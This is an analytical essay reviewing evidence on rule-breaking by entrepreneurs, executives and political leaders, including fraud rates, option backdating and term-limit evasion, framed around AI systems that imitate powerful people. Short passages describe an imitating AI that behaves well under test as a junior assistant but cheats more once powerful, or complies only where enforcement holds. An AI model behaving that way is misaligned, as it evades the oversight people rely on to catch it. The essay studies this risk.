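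If holding a high position makes people behave worse, leaving out demonstrators with bad records doesn't help much. The honest leaders in the game also got worse. A developer who chose people with good records would mostly be relying on records from years when those people had little power. Because the change could happen to nearly anyone, it would also count against Cohen and Hutter's argument for a system trained only on ordinary people, so the problem would not be specific to imitating successful people.

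The two causes would also produce different systems. An imitator learns what the demonstrator did in each situation, and the demonstrator's power is part of that situation. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of the decisions in a record come from people with little power, who cheat 5% of the time, and 10% come from powerful people, who cheat 25% of the time. A system that can't distinguish the two groups will cheat 7% of the time, however much power it has. A system that can distinguish them, which is the better imitator, will cheat 5% of the time while it has little power and 25% of the time once it has a lot. Tests in which it acts as a junior assistant would find only the 5% rate.

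The evidence partly supports both claims, that ruthless people rise to the top and that power changes how people behave. People high in psychopathy or narcissism seem slightly more likely to rise, but there is no visible advantage for Machiavellianism or plain disagreeableness. The evidence that power changes behavior comes from a smaller number of experiments, and the most famous ones are doubtful. If Bendahan and colleagues are right, though, a developer would have to worry less about whom the system imitates and more about how much discretion it has when nobody can overrule it.

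## Rule-breaking by founders and large companies

An imitator learns from what people do, so evidence of conduct is more relevant here than personality questionnaires, which can suggest who might cheat. Economists have looked for misconduct in surveys of teenage delinquency, lawsuits against companies and the dates on executives' stock options. This evidence is closer to the claim in the reply, although much of it concerns whole companies or the owners of fairly small businesses, not individuals at the very top.

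### Crime, legal gaps and open challenge

Some people commit crimes and hide them, such as a manager who reports sales that never took place. Others exploit gaps in the law, for example by booking profits in a country where their company has no real business. Others break a rule openly in the hope of changing it. Ride-hailing companies, for example, opened in many cities whose taxi rules did not allow for them, and many of those cities later rewrote the rules.

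An AI that imitated fraud well would learn to deceive, because fraud succeeds only by deceiving somebody. It would learn something different from a company that openly challenges a rule. Such a company gives officials and rivals a chance to respond, and is sometimes right about the rule. But it can also gain power by becoming so popular before officials act that they no longer dare to stop it.

Zhang and Arvey (2009), in *Rule breaking in adolescence and entrepreneurial status*, similarly distinguish constructive rule-breaking, such as bypassing an obsolete procedure, from destructive rule-breaking, such as ignoring tax regulations out of self-interest. They note that research on entrepreneurs has mostly dealt with the constructive kind and often equates rule-breaking with innovation. Their paper quotes Richard Tait of the games company Cranium as saying that "Orville Wright did not have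 a pilot's license," although Wright broke no rule, since nobody issued pilot's licenses in 1903.

### Teenage delinquents who became entrepreneurs

*Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) uses data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were between 15 and 22. In 1980, participants answered questions about 17 kinds of delinquency, including shoplifting, fighting at school, drug dealing and robbery, and three kinds of trouble with the police. Levine and Rubinstein calculated the share of these 20 questions to which each person answered "yes" and standardized the results. They then looked at the work the same people did from age 25 until about 50.

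To do this, they needed a way to identify entrepreneurs. Self-employment is a poor guide because, in a phrase they take from the economist Edward Glaeser, it makes little distinction between "Michael Bloomberg and a hot dog vendor." They instead used people who owned an incorporated business. Incorporation requires fees and paperwork, but it gives the business a separate legal identity and limits what the owner can lose, which is most useful to someone planning a large and risky investment. Incorporated owners also did work that demanded more analysis, persuasion and management, while carpenters and truck drivers were more common among unincorporated owners. About 85% of those who ended a stretch of self-employment as incorporated owners had also started it that way, so most had not waited for the business to succeed before incorporating.

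Owning an incorporated business is still a loose stand-in for founding a very large company. The median incorporated business had two employees in the year its owner began working in it full-time, so the typical entrepreneur in this study ran a small firm.

| | Salaried workers | Unincorporated owners | Incorporated owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had taken something by force | 4% | 6% | 8% |
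| Had stolen something worth $50 or less | 21% | 23% | 26% |
| Had ever been in a police stop | 18% | 21% | 26% |
| Illicit activity index (standard deviations) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average percentile on an aptitude test | 50.0 | 50.4 | 55.2 |

Eight percent of incorporated owners had taken something by force in their youth, twice the rate among salaried workers. Some of this difference may be due to sex, since 72% of the owners were male and young men get into more trouble than young women. After controlling for sex, race, test scores and self-esteem, Levine and Rubinstein found a coefficient of 0.122 on the illicit activity index. A person one standard deviation higher on the index therefore had about 13% higher odds (e^0.122 ≈ 1.13) of owning an incorporated business instead of holding a salaried job.

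The average conceals a difference between people with high and low test scores. In a version of the model that also allows for family background, one extra standard deviation of illicit activity multiplies the odds by

exp(−0.045 + 0.339 × A)

where A is the person's percentile on the aptitude test, written as a fraction. At the 10th percentile this comes to 0.99, so delinquency makes practically no difference. At the median it comes to 1.13, and at the 90th percentile to 1.30. But incorporated ownership accounts for only about 1.5% of the working years in the survey. Raising the odds by 30% would bring that to 1.9%, so nearly all the clever delinquents did something else. Money helped too. An extra $100,000 in family income, roughly the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile, went with more than 55% higher odds.

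The combination of high test scores and illicit activity also predicted who earned more by starting a business. For this analysis, Levine and Rubinstein compared what white men who worked full-time earned as employees with what they earned as owners. Men who scored above the median on the test and above average on illicit activity gained a median of $6,996 a year when they became incorporated owners, or 12% of what similar salaried men earned. The other men gained $716, or 1%.

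Levine and Rubinstein also looked at only the men who scored in the top quarter of the test, which helps check whether the low scorers in "everyone else" explain the whole difference. Among these top scorers, men with an above-average record of illicit activity had an especially large gain, and the rest had none. This supports the strong version of the reply, because it suggests that ability alone was not enough to make business ownership pay better than a job.

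The result does not show that cheating produced the extra money. People choose whether to start a business, and Levine and Rubinstein say they are not estimating the effect of assigning ownership at random. A restless temperament could lead a boy to shoplift at 16 and to spot a business opportunity at 35, even if he never deceives a customer. The extra money also did not appear in every kind of business. Able men with a delinquent past earned $1,895 a year less, at the median, when they became unincorporated owners.

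In *Successful entrepreneurs are often those who engage in more aggressive, illicit* (2014), a summary for general readers of an early version of their paper, Levine and Rubinstein interpret the index as a sign of risk-taking and a readiness to bend rules. The early version used 23 questions and ranked unincorporated owners below salaried workers on illicit activity, whereas the later paper ranks them above. The finding about incorporated owners appears in both versions, so it is more secure.

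### Minor offenses and serious ones

The index counts a robbery and a school fight as one point each, but a study of Swedes by the psychologist Martin Obschonka and his colleagues separated minor rule-breaking from crime. According to The Local's *School rebels 'most successful' in later life* (2013), the study followed about 1,000 people of the same age from the town of Örebro over 40 years, and one in five of the men and 8% of the women became entrepreneurs. *Antisocial teens more likely to become entrepreneurs* (Primack, 2013) reports that modest antisocial behavior in adolescence predicted entrepreneurship among boys but not among girls, and that committing crimes made no difference. A press release on the German science news service idw quotes Obschonka as saying that early rebellion can be "the basis for a productive and socially acceptable entrepreneurship."

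Zhang and Arvey found a similar pattern in a much smaller group. They compared what 60 business owners and 105 managers, all white men from a registry of Minnesota twins, recalled doing before they left high school. The owners recalled slightly more rule-breaking of a modest kind, such as defying their parents, joining group fights and damaging school property. Their reports of severe rule-breaking, which covered drug use, serious theft and trouble with the police, were no higher than the managers'.

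The correlation for modest rule-breaking was only 0.09, which chance could easily produce in a sample of 165 people. The comparison group was managers, who have done well themselves, so the study doesn't show whether either group broke more rules than ordinary employees.

Levine and Rubinstein's figures on taking things by force seem to conflict with these two studies, since they suggest that some fairly serious offenses were also more common among future owners. Levine and Rubinstein's sample is far larger, but the 8% and 4% are raw figures, not adjusted for sex or test scores, so they are weaker evidence than the result for the index as a whole.

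Some rule-breakers may start businesses because they have no better option, for example when no employer will hire them. Randolph, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring differences in the antisocial behaviors of adolescent rule-breaking*, found significantly higher self-employment among men from poorer backgrounds whose antisocial behavior had been aggressive. They suspect necessity drove these men into business.

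*Why Rebels Build Startups*, a research summary from the Stockholm School of Entrepreneurship (SSES), suggests that capable people who feel strongly about following the rules might never start a company. If so, the people most careful about rules are missing from the pool of founders even before companies compete.

### Whether the delinquents reformed

The teenage evidence matters for an AI that imitates founders only if the behavior lasts into adulthood, and Zhang and Arvey say that their data cannot settle whether it does. The Local reports that Obschonka found little difference in rebellious behavior between adult entrepreneurs and other adults, which suggests that the behavior fades.

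*Childhood misbehavior, toxic personality and leadership* (Buser, 2026) is less reassuring. In 2024, a representative panel of Dutch adults answered eight questions about their childhood, such as how often they talked back to adults, got into physical fights or got in trouble with the police. Thomas Buser, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, divided them into four equal groups by how much they had misbehaved and compared the groups' careers and recent conduct.

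| | Best-behaved quarter | Worst-behaved quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had ever been a manager | 9% | 16% |
| Had ever been an entrepreneur | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Kinds of physical aggression in the past year | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Kinds of social aggression in the past year | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Kinds of rule-breaking in the past year | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Physical aggression here includes swearing at people as well as hitting them, and social aggression includes making fun of someone behind their back. The worst-behaved children became managers more often even though they got less education. When Buser removed the question about the police from the childhood scale, the link with leadership became slightly stronger. This fits the Swedish finding that serious trouble does not help a career.

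Most managers still come from the better-behaved three quarters of children. Buser gives no exact figures for the two middle groups, but their rates of becoming managers should lie between 9% and 16%. The worst-behaved quarter would then account for between 28% and 37% of all managers.

Buser also checked whether the misbehaving children who became managers had reformed, and found that they had not in their treatment of other people. Childhood misbehavior predicted physical and social aggression about as strongly among managers as in the whole sample. The link with adult rule-breaking was not statistically significant among managers, but this is weak evidence of reform. The estimate was 0.16, close to the 0.19 for the whole sample, and the margin of error was wide because the analysis included only 502 managers.

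The same people reported both their childhood misbehavior and their current behavior, and someone who is frank about one may also be frank about the other. The questions covered daily life, so we don't know how these managers behave at work. The study compares managers who misbehaved as children with managers who did not. It does not show that managers as a group behave worse than other people, so Buser and Obschonka could both be right.

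Buser's findings are in tension with those of Anderson and colleagues, who found that disagreeable students gained no more power than others. The Dutch children who misbehaved grew up to be more disagreeable than average, yet they were more likely to become managers. They were also more competitive and more willing to take risks, which may have helped them despite their disagreeableness.

### Estimating the fraud that nobody caught

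Records of corporate misconduct are incomplete because they contain only what somebody discovered. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a way to estimate the rest. Their starting point is a rule of probability:

share of companies committing fraud = share committing fraud that comes to light ÷ chance that a fraud comes to light

The first quantity on the right can be counted directly. To estimate the second, they used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001. After the scandal at Enron, one of Andersen's clients, all the other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reason to look hard for problems, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

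Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their calculation rests on two assumptions. Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at those clients. If both hold, then

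chance that a fraud comes to light = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 3% of former Andersen clients but at only 1% of other companies, a fraud would normally have a one in three chance of being discovered. The actual estimate of that chance was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so the total amount of fraud is about three times the amount detected.

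In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large public companies were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. If only about a third of frauds come to light, the estimated share of large companies committing fraud rises to about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were typical holds up fairly well. Before the collapse, they looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of misconduct or its likelihood. In 2004–2006, once the special attention had passed, the two groups again had similar rates of exposed misconduct. The assumption that scrutiny exposed all fraud is surely too strong, but any fraud it missed would push the true total above 10%.

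Using a detection rate of 0.33 pushes the estimate up. That rate comes from the two measures of problems that auditors were best placed to catch, frauds detected by auditors and corrections to published accounts. For securities fraud, the detection rate from the comparison was 0.47, and dividing 3.4% by that gives about 7%. The economists prefer 0.33 because a new auditor would often miss securities fraud that lay outside the accounts, such as a company's failure to tell investors that it was fixing prices. Their argument is reasonable, but it makes the 10% estimate depend partly on judgment.

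The word "fraud" is also used loosely here. In law, fraud requires a misrepresentation that matters and an intent to deceive. The companies settled these cases before a verdict, so no court established intent, and the economists say they are measuring misconduct or alleged fraud. Under a still looser standard, their estimate rises to 41% of large companies misreporting their accounts in an average year. That figure excludes clerical errors, but they warn against treating all of the misreporting as severe.

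An annual rate also doesn't show how many companies ever cheat. Over a decade, 90% of companies would stay clean if the same tenth cheated every year, but only 35% would if every company had an independent 10% chance of cheating each year. The true share is presumably somewhere in between. The data come from the years around the dot-com boom, and the economists could not tell whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened US financial reporting rules in 2002, reduced cheating.

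For a developer, the detection rate matters as much as the total amount of fraud. Suppose 10 companies in 100 commit fraud, and a third of the frauds come to light. Removing every company with a known case would reduce the share of fraudulent companies in the record only from 10% to about 7%, and the remaining frauds would be those in which the deception worked.

### From the company to the person

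The ten percent estimate is a share of companies, so it doesn't show how many chief executives cheat. A false figure at a large company may come from the chief executive, or from a regional sales office that the chief executive has never visited. There is also no equivalent estimate for ordinary employees or corner shops, so we can't conclude from this one that people at the top cheat more often than anyone else.

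Stock options provide more direct evidence about individuals, because the executive receives the money. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose the shares cost $30 today but cost $20 three weeks ago. If the company backdates a grant of 100,000 options, pretending that it made the grant three weeks ago, the executive gets the right to buy the shares for $1 million less than today's price. US law lets companies grant options at a discount if they disclose and account for it properly, so the offense is usually hiding the discount. A company that openly timed its grants to precede good news would be closer to exploiting a gap in the rules.

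*What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated* (Heron and Lie, 2009) measures backdating without relying on companies to admit it. If companies choose grant dates honestly, share returns in the month before a grant and the month after it should be similar, and the differences between them should center on zero. Backdating selects days that followed a fall in the share price and preceded a rise. The further the differences depart from the expected pattern, the more grants someone must have manipulated. A board might innocently grant options after a bad month, but that would not explain why the price so often rose afterward.

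By this method, Heron and Lie estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 13.6% of all option grants to top executives between 1996 and 2005. The figure was 18.9% for unscheduled grants whose exercise price was the market price on the stated grant date. They also estimated that 29.2% of companies had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive.

PLANSPONSOR's *Study Finds Options Backdating a Common Practice* reported an earlier version of the estimate for companies, in which 2,270 of 7,774, the same 29.2%, appeared to have backdated options. This is a statistical estimate that doesn't identify which companies did it, and the published version also covers other kinds of manipulation. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues, who looked for grants on the day of the month with the lowest share price, arrived at about 12% of companies.

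A board or its pay committee formally awards the options, so an executive could benefit from a false date without having asked for it or known about it. The figures therefore measure how often executives received manipulated grants, and it is unknown how many of those grants involved dishonesty by the executives themselves.

From 29 August 2002, companies had to report grants to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, within two business days, which left little time to look back for a favorable date. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) found that the suspicious pattern in share prices became much weaker after that date. Heron and Lie's later paper estimated that 23.0% of unscheduled market-price grants were manipulated before the rule and 10.0% after it. Among grants reported late, the share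 was still 19.9%.

Executives and directors are unlikely to have become more honest over one summer, so the drop suggests that an external constraint stopped many of them. The late reports suggest that some carried on where the constraint failed. An AI that closely imitated them would also copy the way their compliance depended on enforcement.

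## How political leaders treat limits on their power

Presidential term limits, like the reporting rule for stock options, show how people respond to an external constraint, but presidents have far more power than executives. Over 60% of countries with directly elected presidents limit how long one person may serve, most often to two consecutive terms. A president who reaches the limit must either hand over power or find a way around the rule.

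A president who wants to stay past a term limit may have good motives. He may believe that a peace agreement will collapse under a successor, and most voters may agree. But countries adopt term limits because a president who stays too long can fill the courts and agencies with loyalists, and a president who removes the limit removes a check on himself.

### How researchers counted attempts to stay

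In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Versteeg, Horley and colleagues listed all 234 dates, across 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term ran out between 2000 and August 2018. For each country, they used news reports and earlier research to establish whether the president tried to stay in office, how he tried and whether he succeeded.

Successful attempts are easy to recognize, because the president is still there. For failed ones, Versteeg and colleagues counted any formal step, such as starting a constitutional amendment or bringing a case to court. With less formal proposals, they asked whether the president had taken concrete steps and whether the proposal had caused serious unrest. Three cases show where they drew the line:

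- **Zambia (counted).** Supporters of President Frederick Chiluba harassed opponents of a third term, and a bill was ready for parliament. Chiluba dropped it the day before its introduction because he realized it might lose.
- **Argentina (not counted).** Supporters of President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner suggested a third term and set off huge protests, but she took no action herself.
- **Ghana (not counted).** Former president Jerry Rawlings admitted that he had wanted to stay. He did nothing about it because he knew he would not succeed.

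The study found 60 attempts, and 40 succeeded. It reports that one-third of presidents tried, but 60 out of 234 is only 26%, so "between a quarter and a third" is a safer summary. About half of presidents outside the world's strongest democracies tried. In six of the 60 cases, the person who stood to benefit was a past or future president rather than the one in office.

The count excludes presidents who never reached their term limit, such as those in a country with a two-term limit who lost their first bid for re-election. A president who abolishes term limits counts only once, even if he goes on to rule for decades, because his term limit never comes up again. Colombia's Álvaro Uribe counts twice because he won one extra term and then failed to get another.

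Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts to stay in office when they were due to leave, although the popular image of such a leader is a general who took power in a coup.

### How they tried, and why some failed

These presidents all bent the rules by finding some procedure that made staying in office look legal, rather than simply ignoring the constitution. The table shows the main method in each case.

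| Method | Attempts | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and claiming that earlier terms no longer count | 5 | 5 |
| Getting courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the old president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |
| **All** | **60** | **40** |

Vladimir Putin is the best-known leader to have kept power through a successor he controlled. He became prime minister in 2008 while Dmitry Medvedev held the presidency, and he returned as president in 2012. This method usually fails because a successor with real power may stop taking orders. Angola's José Eduardo dos Santos was the most successful at staying in power by delaying elections. His term was due to end in 2002, the year the country's civil war ended, but he put off elections until 2012, saying the country wasn't ready.

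Of the presidents who tried to amend the constitution, 16 proposed abolishing term limits, and all succeeded. Another 15 asked only for an additional term, and 11 failed. Versteeg and colleagues think that what presidents asked for made little difference to whether they succeeded, and that those strong enough to abolish the limit did so while weaker ones asked for less. Some presidents asked for more as they grew stronger. Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan won the right to two further terms in a 2003 referendum, and in 2016 he held another that removed his limit. If presidents had asked for a single extra term because they wanted no more, we would expect some of them to have been powerful.

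Unexpected resistance defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had majorities in both chambers and the support of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. After the Senate approved an amendment letting presidents run again, protesters burned part of the Congress building, and one protester died. Cartes then wrote to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run.

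The survey's closest measure of ruthlessness is how the 12 presidents who met resistance responded. Four backed down quickly when they saw that the proposal was unpopular. The other eight kept pushing, often by harassing and intimidating their opponents. This suggests that most of the 12 were willing to harm other people to further their ambitions, but the sample is small, and presidents who have already announced an attempt are a poor guide to presidents in general.

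Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop a president from getting around term limits, when it blocked Uribe's second attempt. Niger's court tried to stop its president but failed. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay in office. *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025) describes how challenges to term limits in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua came through the courts and relied on human-rights treaties.

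### Attempts since 2018

Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom around the world, published a more recent count in *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026). In at least 36 countries, the current head of state had changed the rules on term limits to stay in power or had benefited from such a change. In 2025 alone, the presidents of Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau revised term limits or removed other barriers to re-election so that they could rule longer. In Djibouti, lawmakers abolished the age limit so that Ismail Omar Guelleh, in office since 1999, could run for a sixth term.

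This number can't be compared directly with the earlier survey because Freedom House counted leaders in office in July 2026, and leaders who stay too long are more likely to be in office on any given date. If three presidents each leave after ten years and a fourth stays for 30, only one in four overstayed, but that one accounts for half of all the years in office. The 36 countries therefore show how common long rule is, but not that presidents are more likely to try to overstay now than in 2010.

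More than 85% of the leaders who have sought to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. The rest govern countries rated Partly Free. Attempts failed where other people had enough power to block them. In Senegal, the Constitutional Council blocked Macky Sall's attempt to delay the February 2024 election, which took place that March. In Indonesia, powerful figures in Joko Widodo's coalition kept him from seeking a third term.

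Yoweri Museveni's record in Uganda shows the risk of trusting what leaders say about limits on their power before those limits affect them. When he took power in 1986, he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power." Parliament removed the presidential term limit in 2005 and the age limit in 2017, and he won another election in January 2026. He may have been lying in 1986, or he may have meant it and changed his mind after years in office. In either case, an AI that learned from his early speeches would take him for someone who believed in giving up power.

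### Why most presidents left without trying

The survey found that about two-thirds of the presidents who reached their term limit did not try to stay. Some showed restraint by giving up power they could have kept. Others, like Rawlings, wanted to stay but expected to fail. Still others may have been tired of the job or had something better to do, in which case leaving did not show restraint. Versteeg and colleagues mention the appeal of retirement and of honors such as the Ibrahim Prize, which rewards African leaders for good government and requires them to have left office on time.

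Presidents usually try to stay past their term limits only when they expect to succeed, so the number of attempts understates how many would like to stay. Those who fail have often misjudged their chances. People under authoritarian rule tend to hide their real opinions, so a president may believe he is popular until protests start.

Comparing countries with strong and weak institutions gives a rough idea of how much external constraints matter. The survey's two figures, one-third of all presidents and half of those outside the strongest democracies, fit together if the strongest democracies supplied a third of the cases and practically nobody there tried. For every 100 presidents who reached the limit, that would mean:

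| | Strongest democracies | Other countries | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to stay | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Left without trying | 33 | 34 | 67 |

If presidents in the strongest democracies want to stay as often as presidents elsewhere, at least half of the 33 there, or about 17, would have tried to stay under weaker institutions. External constraints would then explain at least 17 of the 67 departures, or about one in four, and at most 50 presidents in 100 could have left out of restraint. The true number is lower if many of the 34 in other countries were in the same position as Rawlings, and we can't derive a minimum from the data.

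The assumption may well be wrong. Politicians raised in strong democracies may sincerely believe in handing over power, and their parties and voters may reject those who don't. In that case, more of the 33 left office out of restraint. American presidents mostly kept to two terms from George Washington until Franklin Roosevelt, although no law required it. But voters might have punished a president who broke the custom, so it was also an external constraint.

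Leaving office is also more dangerous in some countries than in others. Versteeg and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Alexandre Debs, who found that leaders are more likely to step down if they expect good treatment afterward. A president who expects prison may try to stay in office out of fear, but might have retired willingly as president of Portugal. If so, the high rate of such attempts in weaker democracies exaggerates how much their presidents want power.

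The comparison is also partly circular. When a president abolishes term limits, experts are likely to lower the country's democracy rating, so some countries may count as weak democracies because their presidents stayed in office. A better test would use ratings from several years before each president reached the limit.

We can still be fairly confident that a large minority of presidents will try to keep power when they think they can, and that many others would in different circumstances. This supports Matthew Barnett's side of the argument about ability and will, but not the claim that everyone who gains great power tries to keep it, because even outside the strongest democracies about half of presidents made no attempt. To find out how many of those showed restraint, we would have to look at individual leaders who clearly could have stayed in power, as Washington and Nelson Mandela probably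 could have.

A developer who trained an AI to imitate presidents in the strongest democracies would face the same uncertainty, because nearly every example would show a leader leaving on time.

### Billionaires who seek office

Evidence from term limits covers people who already hold political power, but some billionaires seek it after succeeding in another field, when they could stop there. *Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2023) examined more than 2,000 people on the Forbes list of billionaires and found that over 11% had held or sought political office, a high rate even compared with other elite groups known for producing politicians. Those who sought office tended to aim for influential positions, and they usually won.

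In the United States, the figure was only 3.7%. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts found that billionaires enter politics at a much higher rate in autocracies than in democracies, and that a country's number of billionaire politicians doesn't depend only on how many billionaires it has.

Wealth is less secure in an autocracy, which probably explains the pattern better than personal ambition alone, since ambition is unlikely to vary so much with the type of government. An owner whose company depends on permits and state contracts, and who cannot rely on the courts, has good reason to want a seat close to the people who make decisions. A businessman may also join a parliament that never votes against the ruler to show loyalty, or because refusing an invitation could be dangerous, even though the seat gives him little control over anyone.

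American billionaires can seek power without running for office, by donating to campaigns, hiring lobbyists or buying a newspaper, so the low American figure doesn't show that they are uninterested in it. Because counting candidates misses this, 11% could be well below the share of billionaires who seek political influence. It could also overstate the share who want power for its own sake, since some of those counted are mainly protecting their money. The 11% still counts against Vasco Grilo's expectation that people stop reaching for more once they have plenty, at least as a rule with few exceptions.

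### Personality ratings of US presidents

Elections may also favor certain kinds of people before they have any power to keep. Nobody has measured this for most countries, but psychologists have tried for the United States. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) used long questionnaires that 121 biographers, journalists and scholars had filled in about one or more of the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush, describing each man as he was in the five years before he took office. The psychologists used formulas from earlier research to turn the answers into scores for traits associated with psychopathy. *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) did the same for two kinds of narcissism. Grandiose narcissists are flamboyant and domineering, while vulnerable narcissists are fragile and withdrawn.

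The table compares the presidents with the general population. The difference, d, is in standard deviations. The last column shows how well pairs of experts agreed about the same president, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Trait | Difference from population (d) | Agreement between experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boldness ("fearless dominance") | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Impulsive antisociality | 0.06 | 0.34 |
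| Core emotional and interpersonal features of psychopathy, such as lack of guilt | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Antisocial and impulsive lifestyle | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Grandiose narcissism | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Presidents differed from other people more on the core features of psychopathy, which are closer to ruthlessness, than on boldness, the trait Lilienfeld and colleagues emphasize. Presidents were no more impulsive than other people.

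The presidents' gap in grandiose narcissism, 0.78 standard deviations, is about as large as expected from studies of ordinary leaders. Grijalva and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader. If presidents are the top one in a million on some scale of political success, the selection intensity is about 4.95, and the expected gap is 0.16 × 4.95, or 0.79. The close match is partly luck, since "one in a million" is a guess, but it suggests that a weak preference for narcissists at every stage is enough to explain the presidents' scores. With a gap of 0.78, about 10% of presidents, or roughly four of the 42, would score as high as the top 2% of the population.

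Some evidence suggests that these traits helped presidents win votes, though voters may find such men less attractive as incumbents than as candidates. Presidents who scored higher on the core features of psychopathy were more likely to have won by a landslide, and those high in grandiose narcissism were more likely to have won the popular vote. However, neither boldness nor grandiose narcissism was significantly related to re-election. Among presidents who served one term or less, the more narcissistic were more likely to have lost a bid for another term.

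Historians rated bolder presidents higher on leadership, persuasion and handling crises, though boldness typically explained only 3% to 6% of the variation in ratings. Boldness was unrelated to unethical conduct. Presidents with more grandiose narcissism were better at persuading the public and setting the agenda, but they were also more likely to face impeachment proceedings and to behave unethically. The scale for unethical behavior included abusing power, stealing, and bending or breaking rules.

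Watts and colleagues then checked which part of narcissism was responsible. Nearly all of the good associations lost statistical significance when they controlled for extraversion, and the bad ones lost it when they controlled for agreeableness. This fits what Grijalva and colleagues found about extraversion among students. Lyndon Johnson scored highest of all the presidents on grandiose narcissism. These results give a developer who wants an AI with his persuasive skills some reason to hope that those skills don't depend on his readiness to mistreat people.

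### Weaknesses of rating the dead

The experts had never met most of these presidents, and they knew how every presidency had turned out. They were asked to describe each man as he was before he took office, but they still knew what he did later. A biographer who knows that Theodore Roosevelt took on powerful businessmen as president will probably see boldness in his youth too. Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that the experts didn't know they were rating boldness, because the scores came from answers to general personality questions. That makes deliberate bias unlikely, but an expert's overall opinion of a president, good or bad, could still affect every answer.

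Each expert rated only the president or presidents they had studied, so nobody applied the same standard to all 42. Washington and Jefferson had at least ten raters each, while Zachary Taylor and Chester Arthur had one each. Two of the psychologists who wrote the study of narcissism supplied the scores for George W. Bush. The experts who rated personality also rated unethical behavior, so a bad opinion of a president could influence both ratings and create a link between them. Impeachment is a better measure because it is on the public record, but very few presidents have faced it.

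The comparison with the general population is also imperfect because the questionnaire's standard scores come from a version designed for friends, relatives and others who know the person well. Friends tend to be kinder raters than a historian working from letters and hostile newspapers, which could explain some of the gap in coldness and arrogance. The gaps also depend on the spread of scores among the presidents, which may not match the spread in the population.

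The main weakness of these studies is that they include only winners. To show that voters prefer bold or narcissistic candidates, researchers would have to rate the losing candidates too. Nearly everyone who runs for president may have these traits, in which case voters' choices would do little to explain why presidents have them.

### Candidates facing criminal charges in India

India has data on losing candidates as well as winners, because candidates for its parliament must declare any pending criminal cases in a sworn statement. The Association for Democratic Reforms, an Indian group that monitors elections, reported that about 20% of candidates in the 2024 general election had declared such cases, compared with 46% of the winners. Candidates with a declared case won 15.3% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the others.

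These figures don't mean that a criminal charge triples a candidate's chances of winning, because thousands of independents with no hope of winning pull down the average for candidates without charges. Parties may also choose accused candidates because those candidates are rich enough to pay for their own campaigns. A charge also isn't a conviction. Some cases arise from protests, and rivals can bring others for political reasons.

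Still, the charges are public, and many voters elect these candidates. The political scientist Milan Vaishnav argues in *When Crime Pays* (2017) that some voters see a criminal reputation as an advantage because, where the state is weak and communities compete for its help, they want a representative who will break rules on their behalf. If he is right, these voters knowingly choose law-breakers, and the winners of such elections will be more willing to break the law than the losers.

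The economists Nishith Prakash, Marc Rockmore and Yogesh Uppal compared Indian state constituencies where a candidate accused of crimes had narrowly won with those where one had narrowly lost. They measured economic activity by how bright each area looked from space at night. Areas that had elected the accused candidate grew more slowly. A reputation for breaking rules may have helped these politicians get elected, but their constituents seem to have been worse off as a result.

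## How survivorship bias distorts the record of success

India's election data are unusual because they include the losers. Failed companies stop publishing annual reports, and few publishers want the life story of someone who never got past middle management. This survivorship bias affects both how well ruthless conduct seems to work and how much of the record comes from ruthless people.

### How risky conduct comes to look profitable

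Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, set out the problem in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). According to Krakovsky's (2004) article for Stanford's business school, he got the idea at a seminar about people who had started several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought these qualities were "also necessary in order to fail spectacularly," since someone who gives up early or can't raise money never has much to lose.

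His argument has four steps:

1. Some practices make results more variable without making them better or worse on average.
2. Companies with very bad results close or change course, and managers with very bad results lose their jobs.
3. Risky practices produce more of these very bad results, so more of the people who followed them disappear from view.
4. The risk-takers who remain are disproportionately the lucky ones, so their results are better, on average, than those of the cautious people who remain.

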